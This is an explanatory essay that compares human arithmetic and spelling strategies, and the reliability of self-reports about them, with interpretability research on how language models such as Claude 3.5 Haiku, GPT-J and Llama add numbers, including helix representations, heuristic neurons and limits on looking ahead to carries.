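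How a person adds can also depend on how the sum is written, what they have practiced and what else they are doing. People report more counting and splitting when a sum appears as "six + seven" than as 6 + 7. Metcalfe suspected that number words look unfamiliar in a sum, which discourages people from searching their memory. After practice with some of these word sums, people reported more retrieval even on new sums made from the same words. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, fewer people also reported counting, and more reported retrieval, when they had to check sums while doing something else.

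### Larger sums and carries

People take longer over larger sums, a finding so reliable that one review of it is titled "What everyone finds". Groen and Parkman (1972) timed first-graders on small sums and found that each extra unit in the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds. This suggests that the children counted up from the larger number. Doubles such as 3 + 3 were an exception, presumably because the children had memorised them. In adults the increase was only 20 milliseconds per unit, which seemed too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer but count at a child's pace on about 5% of sums, which would average out to 20 milliseconds per unit.

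Metcalfe reports an experiment in which 24 students read two numbers, added them and judged whether a proposed total was right. The whole process took 2.6 seconds for single-digit sums up to 10, 3.1 seconds for larger single-digit sums and 5.6 seconds for two-digit sums, while errors rose from 1.3% to 6.3%. Every two-digit pair needed a carry, so these figures can't separate the effect of carrying from that of larger numbers.

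Other experiments have varied the number of carries directly. Fürst and Hitch (2000) had people add three-digit numbers while doing a second task that repeatedly made them switch attention. This disrupted their addition more when the sum had more carries. A person who carries has to remember the 1 while adding the next column, and it is easy to forget.

### A sense of rough size

People can also estimate an answer without working it out. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people represent a number as digits, as a word, and as an approximate quantity on a mental number line. In his view, exact sums rely mostly on words and memorised facts, while estimates rely on the number line.

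In 1991, Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient whose brain damage had left him unable to do exact arithmetic. He would accept that 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. A single case can mislead, since the damage may have affected several abilities at once, but an experiment with healthy people also suggests that exact arithmetic and estimation rely on at least partly different abilities. Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999) taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one of their languages. The participants were slower to give exact answers when tested in the other language, but equally fast in both when choosing the closer of two estimates.

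People can check an answer by its rough size. Someone who gets 715 for 47 + 38 may notice that two numbers below 50 can't add up to more than 100. In experiments, people reject 4 + 3 = 15 faster than 4 + 3 = 8, which suggests that they don't always calculate the total before judging the equation.

### Two routes to a spelling

People can likewise spell a word by recalling all its letters, or work it out by breaking its sound into parts and writing letters for each part. They need recall to spell "yacht" reliably, because the sound gives no hint of the "ch". When they hear a new surname over the telephone, they have to work from its sound, though the spelling of similar words may help.

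Spelling from sound and spelling from memory lead to different errors. Someone who spells "yacht" from its sound writes something like "yot", which sounds right when read aloud. Someone who half remembers the word may write "yahct", with the right letters in the wrong order. But a person who knows the correct order could also write "yahct" by accident, so the error alone doesn't show that their memory failed.

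Brain damage can spare one spelling route and harm the other. Shallice (1981) described a man who could still write more than 90% of the real words he heard but fewer than 20% of invented ones, which he could not spell from memory. Beauvois and Dérouesné (1981) described a French speaker with the reverse problem, who could write invented words but misspelled irregular real words in ways that would have sounded correct. It is hard to explain both cases as the weakening of a single route.

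Healthy people mix the routes. Ruth Campbell (1983) dictated invented words and found that people tended to spell them like real words they had just heard, writing the same syllable as "prain" after "brain" and "prane" after "crane". Children also switch between methods, much as they do in arithmetic. Rittle-Johnson and Siegler (1999) saw first- and second-graders recall spellings, sound words out, compare them with words they knew, apply rules, and write a word down to see if it looked right.

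### Letters that readers miss

Readers can miss letters in words they know how to spell. The phrase "the result of years of scientific study" contains three f's, and people who count quickly often find only the one in "scientific".

Alice Healy (1976) gave students printed passages and asked them to circle every t. They missed the t in "the" much more often than in other words, although they could all spell "the". Healy concluded that practised readers take in very common words as units and move on before they have identified the separate letters. Later researchers argued that the role of "the" in the sentence matters too, because readers use such words to work out the structure and then turn their attention to the words that carry the content.

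The mistake goes away when people slow down and spell each word out. People can count the letters in a long word they can't see in the same way, by saying the letters silently and keeping a tally. This takes time and attention, and people don't do it in ordinary reading.

### Reasons people give for what they did

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people's accounts of how they reached an answer are often unreliable. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

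In another study, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Across several such word pairs, the hidden prompt doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the process, and that when asked for a cause, they offer one that seems plausible. In support, they found that outsiders who had only read about an experiment often guessed the same causes that the participants had reported. On this view, a report can be correct, but only because the plausible cause happened to be the real one.

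The stocking study is a slightly unfair test, however. Each shopper saw only one arrangement, and the effect of position shows up only when many shoppers are compared. Even someone with perfect access to their own thoughts might not have known that they would have chosen differently if the stockings had been arranged differently.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this difficulty by asking people about a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps, counting those they said afterwards they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't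 made, and some mentioned details that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Independent judges found these explanations about as confident and detailed as the ones people gave for their real choices. So a fluent, specific explanation is poor evidence that the speaker remembers the reason. But people may have had no clear reason for preferring one face, whereas someone who has just turned 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1 has gone through steps they could remember.

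### Reports made during the task

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon built their reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), on this difference. They argued that researchers should ask what information a person was attending to at the time. People can report this accurately if they speak while doing the task or immediately afterwards. The reports become unreliable when people answer much later, when the question concerns something they never attended to, or when it asks why they did something instead of what they were thinking. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions fit one of these descriptions.

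Someone adding 36 and 59 aloud might say "36 and 60, 96, so 95", voicing numbers they had in mind anyway. If the experimenter asks why they rounded up, they have to construct an explanation, and doing so may change how they do the next sum. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud slowed people down but hardly affected how well they did, while asking them to explain themselves usually improved their performance.

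Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud reveals little about a process that has become automatic, because such a process leaves no intermediate steps in mind.

### How accurate are reports about arithmetic?

Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that adults' reports of how they added two digits depended on the experimenter's instructions, even though people should be well placed to describe a task that takes about a second when they are asked straight afterwards. Some groups received instructions that favoured retrieving the answer from memory, others received instructions that favoured other strategies, and the strategies they reported shifted accordingly. People may have misdescribed what they did, or they may have described it correctly but added differently because of the instructions. To guard against the second possibility, Uittenhove and colleagues collected reports only after they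 had finished timing their participants.

Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007) tried to find out how people add without asking them to report their method. After some sums, they showed a number and asked whether it had been one of the two in the problem. A person who had split 28 + 13 into 28 + 10 + 3 would have extra numbers in mind and should take longer to answer. The average time was 1,180 milliseconds after small sums, 1,358 after larger single-digit sums and 1,562 after two-digit sums. When people had compared the numbers instead of adding them, the times hardly differed between the three kinds of problem.

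Metcalfe and Jamie Campbell repeated the experiment but sometimes asked whether the new number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the original problem. People were still 162 milliseconds slower to answer this question after a two-digit sum than after a two-digit comparison. The difference was 390 milliseconds for the memory question, so up to 40% of the effect may have come from switching away from a harder task. In later experiments, the test also didn't distinguish addition from multiplication, although adults use counting and splitting more for addition. Metcalfe concluded that the test can't replace self-reports. The argument from addition and multiplication is a little circular, since much of the evidence that adults solve them differently comes from the self-reports the test was meant to check.

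People's reports of how they do arithmetic are informative. Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic*, found that people's ratings of their strategies predicted their performance better than any other measure in the study. In the Geneva experiment, the share of students who reported retrieving an answer correlated at −0.90 with the average response time across the 81 sums, so the sums that more students said they remembered were generally answered faster. But for the small sums alone, excluding doubles, the correlation was only −0.25.

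### Remembering, or counting too fast to notice?

Researchers have long disagreed about how adults solve those small sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, again raised the possibility that adults still count when they add numbers up to 4, but so quickly that they think they are remembering the answer. Uittenhove and colleagues tested this by having students answer every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 six times. A week later, the students solved each sum once more and said how they had done it.

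The main analysis covered the 51 students who reported retrieving nearly all the small sums. If they had really retrieved the answers, the size of the numbers shouldn't have mattered much. For most kinds of small sum it didn't:

| Sums with a total of 10 or less | Example | Extra time for each unit in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers, both 4 or less | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Doubles | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
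| A number above 4, plus 1 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other small sums | 6 + 3 | −5 ms (no reliable effect) |

Solving time rose most steeply with the size of the numbers on the easiest and most familiar sums, the opposite of what one would expect if practice turns counting into memory. Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that people solve 3 + 2 by moving three steps and then two along an internal sequence of numbers, at roughly 50 milliseconds a step. They suggest this process is limited to numbers up to 4 because people can attend to only so many items at once. A process with several steps also fits the finding that students with a small working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds) needed 70 milliseconds per unit on these sums, compared with 29 for those with a large one.

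Defenders of retrieval reply that memory can produce the same pattern. In Campbell's 1995 model, related facts compete during recall, and the competition gets stronger as the numbers grow. These defenders also doubt that anything special happens at 4, since the times keep rising up to a total of 8 if you exclude sums to 9 and 10, which may be unusually easy. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) answer that there is no good reason to exclude those sums, and that Campbell's model wrongly predicts a similar increase for the other small sums.

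The case for counting is weakened because the students described their strategies only after practising each sum six times. Some may have counted slowly and deliberately in the first week, then retrieved the answer from memory in the second. A few of these slow trials could create much of the increase.

Experiments on practice also favour retrieval. If people use a general counting procedure, practising 4 + 3 should make them faster at 3 + 2. Campbell and Beech (2014) found no such benefit, although practice carried over between sums with a zero, which people can solve by a rule. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 children and found that by the sixth grade the effect of size had disappeared for doubles but not for other sums. They argue that this fits retrieval better, because the counting theory predicts a break between the very small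 sums and the rest. However, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that as children get older, a brain region involved in processing numbers responds more strongly to the size of very small sums, which would be unexpected if they were giving up counting.

Both sides could be partly right. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a program that uses either counting or retrieval, depending on which it predicts will be faster, and that gets faster at counting with practice. The program reproduced data from adults who spent three weeks learning to add numbers to letters, as in A + 2 = C. The adults memorised the problems with larger numbers first, presumably because counting those took longest. At the end, the program was still using both strategies. Adults who add digits may also use both, though the lack of transfer from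 4 + 3 to 3 + 2 suggests that they mostly retrieve.

The students' reports can't show whether they remembered an answer or counted to it very quickly. Their instructions defined retrieval as when "you remember the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind", and an answer from a very fast, unconscious count would also seem to come spontaneously. The students may therefore have described their experience accurately but been wrong about how they added.

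## How does a model add two small numbers without writing anything down?

Researchers can study how a model adds by looking at its activations instead of relying on reports and response times. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model gives the answer, 95, in one forward pass, without writing any steps.

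To make the computation readable, the researchers trained a second network to imitate much of what happens inside Claude, using 30 million features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered others, and drew the main influences as an attribution graph. The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude, and the researchers test it with interventions.

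### An estimate and a last digit

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path deals with rough size. A feature for adding a number near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. "Near 92" is the researchers' label for a range of sums that includes the correct answer, 95. Another path deals only with last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5.

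Neither path gives the answer by itself. Many numbers end in 5, but 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate only has to be within 4 of the true sum for the last digit to determine the answer. The full graph is more complicated and includes a third path of intermediate precision.

The method taught in school would carry a 1 here. The graph shows no carry step, although when asked how it got the answer, Claude mentions one. Claude doesn't need to carry because its estimate of the whole sum already includes what the 6 and the 9 contribute.

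The feature for the 6 and 9 endings works like an entry in the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. Anthropic's researchers argue that the model needs such entries. Suppose a single feature had to respond to every pair of numbers that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. A feature adds up the influences of its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Together, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 involve the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the totals for the first two are both above zero, the total for at least one of the other two must be too. The feature would then also respond to a sum that makes 4 or 6. The model therefore can't go straight from the two numbers to their sum and needs a step in between that recognises particular combinations.

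### Ten thousand sums

A feature's label, such as "sums near 92", is a guess until someone checks when the feature is active. For small sums, researchers can check every case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activity on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other.

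On this grid, a feature that responds to the size of one number makes a horizontal or vertical stripe. A feature for sums near 92 makes a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total, such as 36 + 56 and 46 + 46, lie on a diagonal. A feature for sums ending in 5 makes a set of parallel diagonals, ten apart. The feature for 6 and 9 makes evenly spaced dots, because it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It responds to 16 + 29 and 59 + 36 but not to 35 + 60, which also ends in 5.

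Before they had these plots, Anthropic's researchers looked at ordinary text in which the 6 and 9 feature was active and wrongly concluded that the feature was for sums ending in 5. Their mistake with such a simple feature is a reason to trust their labels for vaguer concepts less.

### Suppressing one path

The researchers tested whether Claude uses the two paths by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the feature for a 6 ending, Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still in the nineties, so only the last digit had changed. When they suppressed the size features instead, the estimate weakened but the last-digit path was unaffected. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate.

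When the researchers suppressed the feature for the combination of 6 and 9, Claude's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers. We would expect this if the estimate narrows the answer to a few candidates and the last digit picks one of them.

It is unclear why Claude gave these particular wrong answers. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the answer of 91 when the 9 was suppressed, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

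### The same feature in tables and citations

The 6 and 9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a list of astronomical measurements, each with a start and end time. The earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs, where the next entry was due to rise by $8,970, from $26,880 to over $35,000.

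One odd case is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960 and the number goes up by one each year, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Claude apparently did this sum to predict the year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

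Claude can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely output, but other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that Claude simply memorised "36 + 59 = 95". Claude has a component that does one part of addition, and it uses that component wherever that part is needed. Researchers don't yet know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

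### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found something similar in other models (GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). They looked at individual neurons, the units within a layer that each produce a single number. In the layers where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do most of the arithmetic.

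Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the problem. Take 226 − 68. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond because 226 is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but 158 gets a little support from many of them and ends up with the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a heuristic being a rule of thumb. The neurons respond to:

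- a range, such as results between 150 and 180
- a remainder, such as numbers that are even
- a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the ones place
- two identical numbers, as in 68 − 68, where the neuron promotes the answer 0
- a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7 (only in division)

Some neurons respond to both numbers and promote answers directly. Others respond to only one number, and mostly supply information to later layers.

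For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one heuristic. But the test was fairly loose. A neuron passed if there was a 60% overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the heuristic covers, and the researchers compared each neuron with many ranges, remainders and patterns.

The better evidence comes from ablation, which means switching neurons off. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Most answers were still correct, presumably because other heuristics also contribute to each answer. The researchers then took one problem at a time and switched off neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons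 from other heuristics. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. This suggests that the model didn't fail for lack of relevant heuristics.

The heuristics developed gradually during Pythia's training, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. This is unlike grokking, in which a rule appears suddenly. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many memorised rules, each covering part of the problem, rather than memorising whole sums or following a proper algorithm.

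### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first ask how a model represents a number. They examined GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

In all three models, part of the activation for a number grows steadily as the number grows. Other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. We can picture something that repeats as a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. If the hand goes round while the whole clock moves steadily forward, its tip traces a helix, the shape of a spring. The formula is:

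h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the activation for the number a. B(a) contains nine values, namely a itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four circles. C is a table of weights, fitted to the particular model, that turns these nine values into the thousands of values in an activation.

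A formula that fits the activations well might still describe something the model doesn't use. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum, replaced the activation for its first number with the activation for a different number, and measured how much this favoured the new correct answer. On their scale, the real activation had an effect of 8.34. A substitute built from the nine-value formula had an effect of 7.21, compared with 3.09 for one built from nine powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on). So the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses when it adds. The formula did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, for which the model probably uses additional information.

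With numbers on circles, a model can add by adding angles. Four hours after nine o'clock, the hour hand points to one, because it has gone past the top and started again. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock method, a name from earlier work on very small networks. For 36 + 59, leaving out full turns, it goes like this:

| Circle repeats every | Angle for each unit | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
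|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give 94 or 96 instead of 95. The circle of 2 rules out both, since they are even, and the circle of 5 rules out 93 and 97. All four circles place 95 and 195 at the same point, but the part that grows steadily can distinguish them.

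This may be why models use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100. The fit was nearly perfect (an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect), but adding positions along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

They could also see roughly where the work happens in GPT-J's 28 layers. Mostly in layers 9 to 14, the model copies information about both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. What Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find is how the model turns two angles into one. They suspect that it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

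cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 36 and 59 on the circle of 10, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which is about −1, the cosine of 180°. But a model could get the same result in other ways, and very small networks trained to add on a circle don't all use the same method.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though it also represents the months as a circle of 12, where it could find the answer by moving half-way round.

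The researchers showed this by moving part of an activation from one prompt to another. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, occasionally answered 114, and never named a month. Answering 114 would be a strange mistake for a person, but 14 and 114 lie at the same point on all four of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles.

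When Llama names the wrong month, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For questions like "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, the researchers could recover the correct sum from 63% of the wrong answers they tested.

Feucht and colleagues also traced the sum to 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle for its cycle, whose length depends on how active the neuron is. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in each group add up to one that points towards 22. Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched them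 off, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

This is part of what Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number through one set of weights and the other through a second set, then multiply the results. The trigonometric rule needs products like these. But the researchers haven't shown that the neurons compute that rule, and in plain sums every neuron responds to a mixture of both numbers.

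### Words, code and three numbers at once

If the neurons that do 36 + 59 worked only on symbols, we would have learned little from the findings so far about how a model adds in ordinary use. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small Llama 3 models the same problems written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. Switching off these shared neurons made the models much worse at arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

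Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that a model solved in one form and failed in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of multiplications. They conclude that the failures come from the same neurons being in the wrong state, not from the model using different neurons. But these neurons push the model towards a particular answer, so copying their activity from a correct attempt more or less copies the answer. The result shows that the neurons control the model's answer in each form, but it doesn't explain why the failed attempt went wrong.

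The shared neurons also tend to implement similar heuristics in each form, though the match is far from exact. In the largest of the three models, 53.9% of the addition neurons fell into the same categories in every form, and the average for all four operations was 30.6%.

A model can also combine rough and exact information when it writes an answer one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. In their smaller example, 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, and the model must add the carry from the columns to the right. The tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, which contribute 1.4 and 0.11 hundreds, or 1.51 in all. The carry is the whole part, 1. They found that the model's activations vary smoothly with the unrounded value, as if the model estimated 1.51 and then rounded down.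 Errors cluster where this value is close to a whole number and a slight misestimate changes the carry.

This account involves a carry, but the account of Claude does not. This may be because Qwen has to produce one digit at a time, whereas Claude produces 95 all at once.

### One mechanism or several?

The researchers use different words for what they found, and sometimes present their accounts as rivals. Nikankin and colleagues say the models don't use an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do.

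The two accounts differ largely because the helix mostly describes how the model represents numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers is using a number's position on the circle of 2, and one that responds to results ending in 5 is using the circle of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this idea on GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They described the most important 1% of its neurons using only waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100, plus a steady trend. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with these descriptions, the model still performed about 75% as well. Claude's two paths are consistent with this explanation. The last-digit path provides the same information as the circle of 10, and the estimate provides what a rough reading of the circle of 100 would.

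Researchers still disagree about how models combine the two numbers. A table of last digits needs a separate entry for each pair, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, while a rotation treats every pair alike. Damage to one table entry could therefore spoil 36 + 59 and leave 37 + 58 intact, but damage to a rotation should affect both. The study of months suggests that the two methods can be hard to tell apart. One of Llama's neurons combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for offsets that are one more than a multiple of 5, much like an entry in a table. Yet the neurons in its group jointly produce an angle, as the Clock method requires. So a model might use something like table entries to carry out a rotation.

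Waves and circles explain only part of how models add. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude for numbers that start with particular digits, such as a 9 or a 95, which don't fit the wave description. The helix for the sum also explains less of what happens in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified method. These models seem to share a general approach, in which they work out several partial facts about the sum at once and give the answer that fits them all, though the details probably differ from model to model.

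### How this compares with a person

The feature for 6 and 9 resembles a memorised sum, and most people have memorised at least some single-digit sums. Claude may even rely on memory more than people do. The students in Geneva said they worked out most of the larger single-digit sums, and 6 + 9 is one of those. But a person who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 gets both digits, while Claude's feature supplies only the 5.

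Like models, people seem to estimate and calculate exactly in partly different ways. But a person adding in columns doesn't need an estimate, though they can use one afterwards to notice that 715 can't be right. In Claude, the estimate determines the tens digit, and without it the model would have only the last digit, 5.

The steps also happen in a different order. In the schoolbook method, a person adds the ones before the tens because the ones may produce a carry. Claude's paths run in parallel and combine near the end. A person could imitate this by thinking "about 92, and it ends in 5, so 95". This would work, but it isn't one of the strategies people usually report, such as splitting or rounding.

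Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the model's circles of 10 and 100 have the same structure as written digits. The ones digit starts again every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100, like the wheels of a mileage counter. The circles of 2 and 5 have no equivalent in written numbers. People know that an even number plus an odd one is odd, but they don't need this to add. None of the three representations of number in Dehaene's theory is circular.

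Errors give the clearest evidence that the routes differ. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A child who answers 85 to 36 + 59 has probably forgotten to carry. If GPT-J made the same mistake, its answers should be 10 too low mainly on sums where the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among these errors than among the others. They think the mistake happens later, when the model converts the sum's helix into an answer. Numbers exactly 10 apart share a position on the circle of 10, so the model gives a good deal of support to 85 and 105 as well as to the correct answer, 95.

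People and the model seem to follow different sequences of steps, as far as we can tell from what people report and the mistakes they make. The comparison doesn't extend to the brain processes behind those steps. Nobody has traced what happens in a person's brain when they recall that 6 and 9 make 15, and it may well involve many processes running side by side.

### Older models and chosen examples

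These findings come from small or old models. GPT-J and Pythia get about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes may learn different methods, so the strongest current models could well add differently.

The tracing method has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are all successes. People also have to group and label the features by hand. The graphs take as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from, so they can't explain how it chose them. Addition suffers less from these problems than most tasks because researchers can run every sum and see exactly when each feature is active, which they can't do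 for a medical question.

Models also differ in how they read numbers. GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models read 36 as a single token. Google's Gemma 2 9B reads it as a 3 followed by a 6, so it has to combine the digits before it can place the number on a helix. Nikankin and colleagues note that the schoolbook method depends on handling digits separately, and that models which read one digit at a time might add differently.

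## What changes when the calculation is long or is written out?

When Claude adds 36 and 59, the whole answer fits into one token. Longer answers take several tokens, and the model writes them from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digits first. Carries move from right to left, which is why the schoolbook method works out the leading digit last.

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, so the answer starts with 3, or with 4 if there is a carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if there is one from the ones. The ones digits add up to 12, which gives that carry, and the answer is 402. If the tens digits had added up to anything other than 9, the first digit of the answer would not have depended on the ones digits.

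### Looking one digit ahead

Models that write one digit at a time seem to use the next column when choosing a digit, but mostly not the columns beyond it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B just before the models wrote the hundreds digit of a sum. The probes identified the hundreds digit reliably and the tens digit less well. They identified the ones digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

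Baeumel and colleagues turned this into a rule. Let t be the total of the digits in the next column, and m the largest carry that column could receive. The carry out of that column then lies between ⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are equal, the model can determine the carry. If they differ, it guesses. With two numbers, m is 1, so the model guesses only when t is 9.

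They tested the rule on five sets of 100 sums and counted how often the hundreds digit was right:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens digits give a carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens digits make 9, ones give a carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
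| Tens digits make 9, ones give no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Nearly all the errors are where the rule predicts them, but the models did better than guessing. If a model used no information from the ones digits, a bias towards carrying or not carrying would raise its score in one of the last two rows and lower it equally in the other, so the two scores should add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%, so these models must be using some information from the ones digits, though not enough to be reliable.

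The noisy estimate that Wen and colleagues describe would explain this. In 147 + 255, the tens and ones add up to 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 hundreds, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry.

A wrong first digit also affects the digits after it. If a model starts the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, it tends to continue with 391 instead of 301, which keeps the answer close to the correct 401. A child who forgot the carry from the ones would also write 391. But when a model gets 256 + 142 wrong, it tends to write 400 instead of 398, and a forgotten carry can't explain that error because the sum has no carries.

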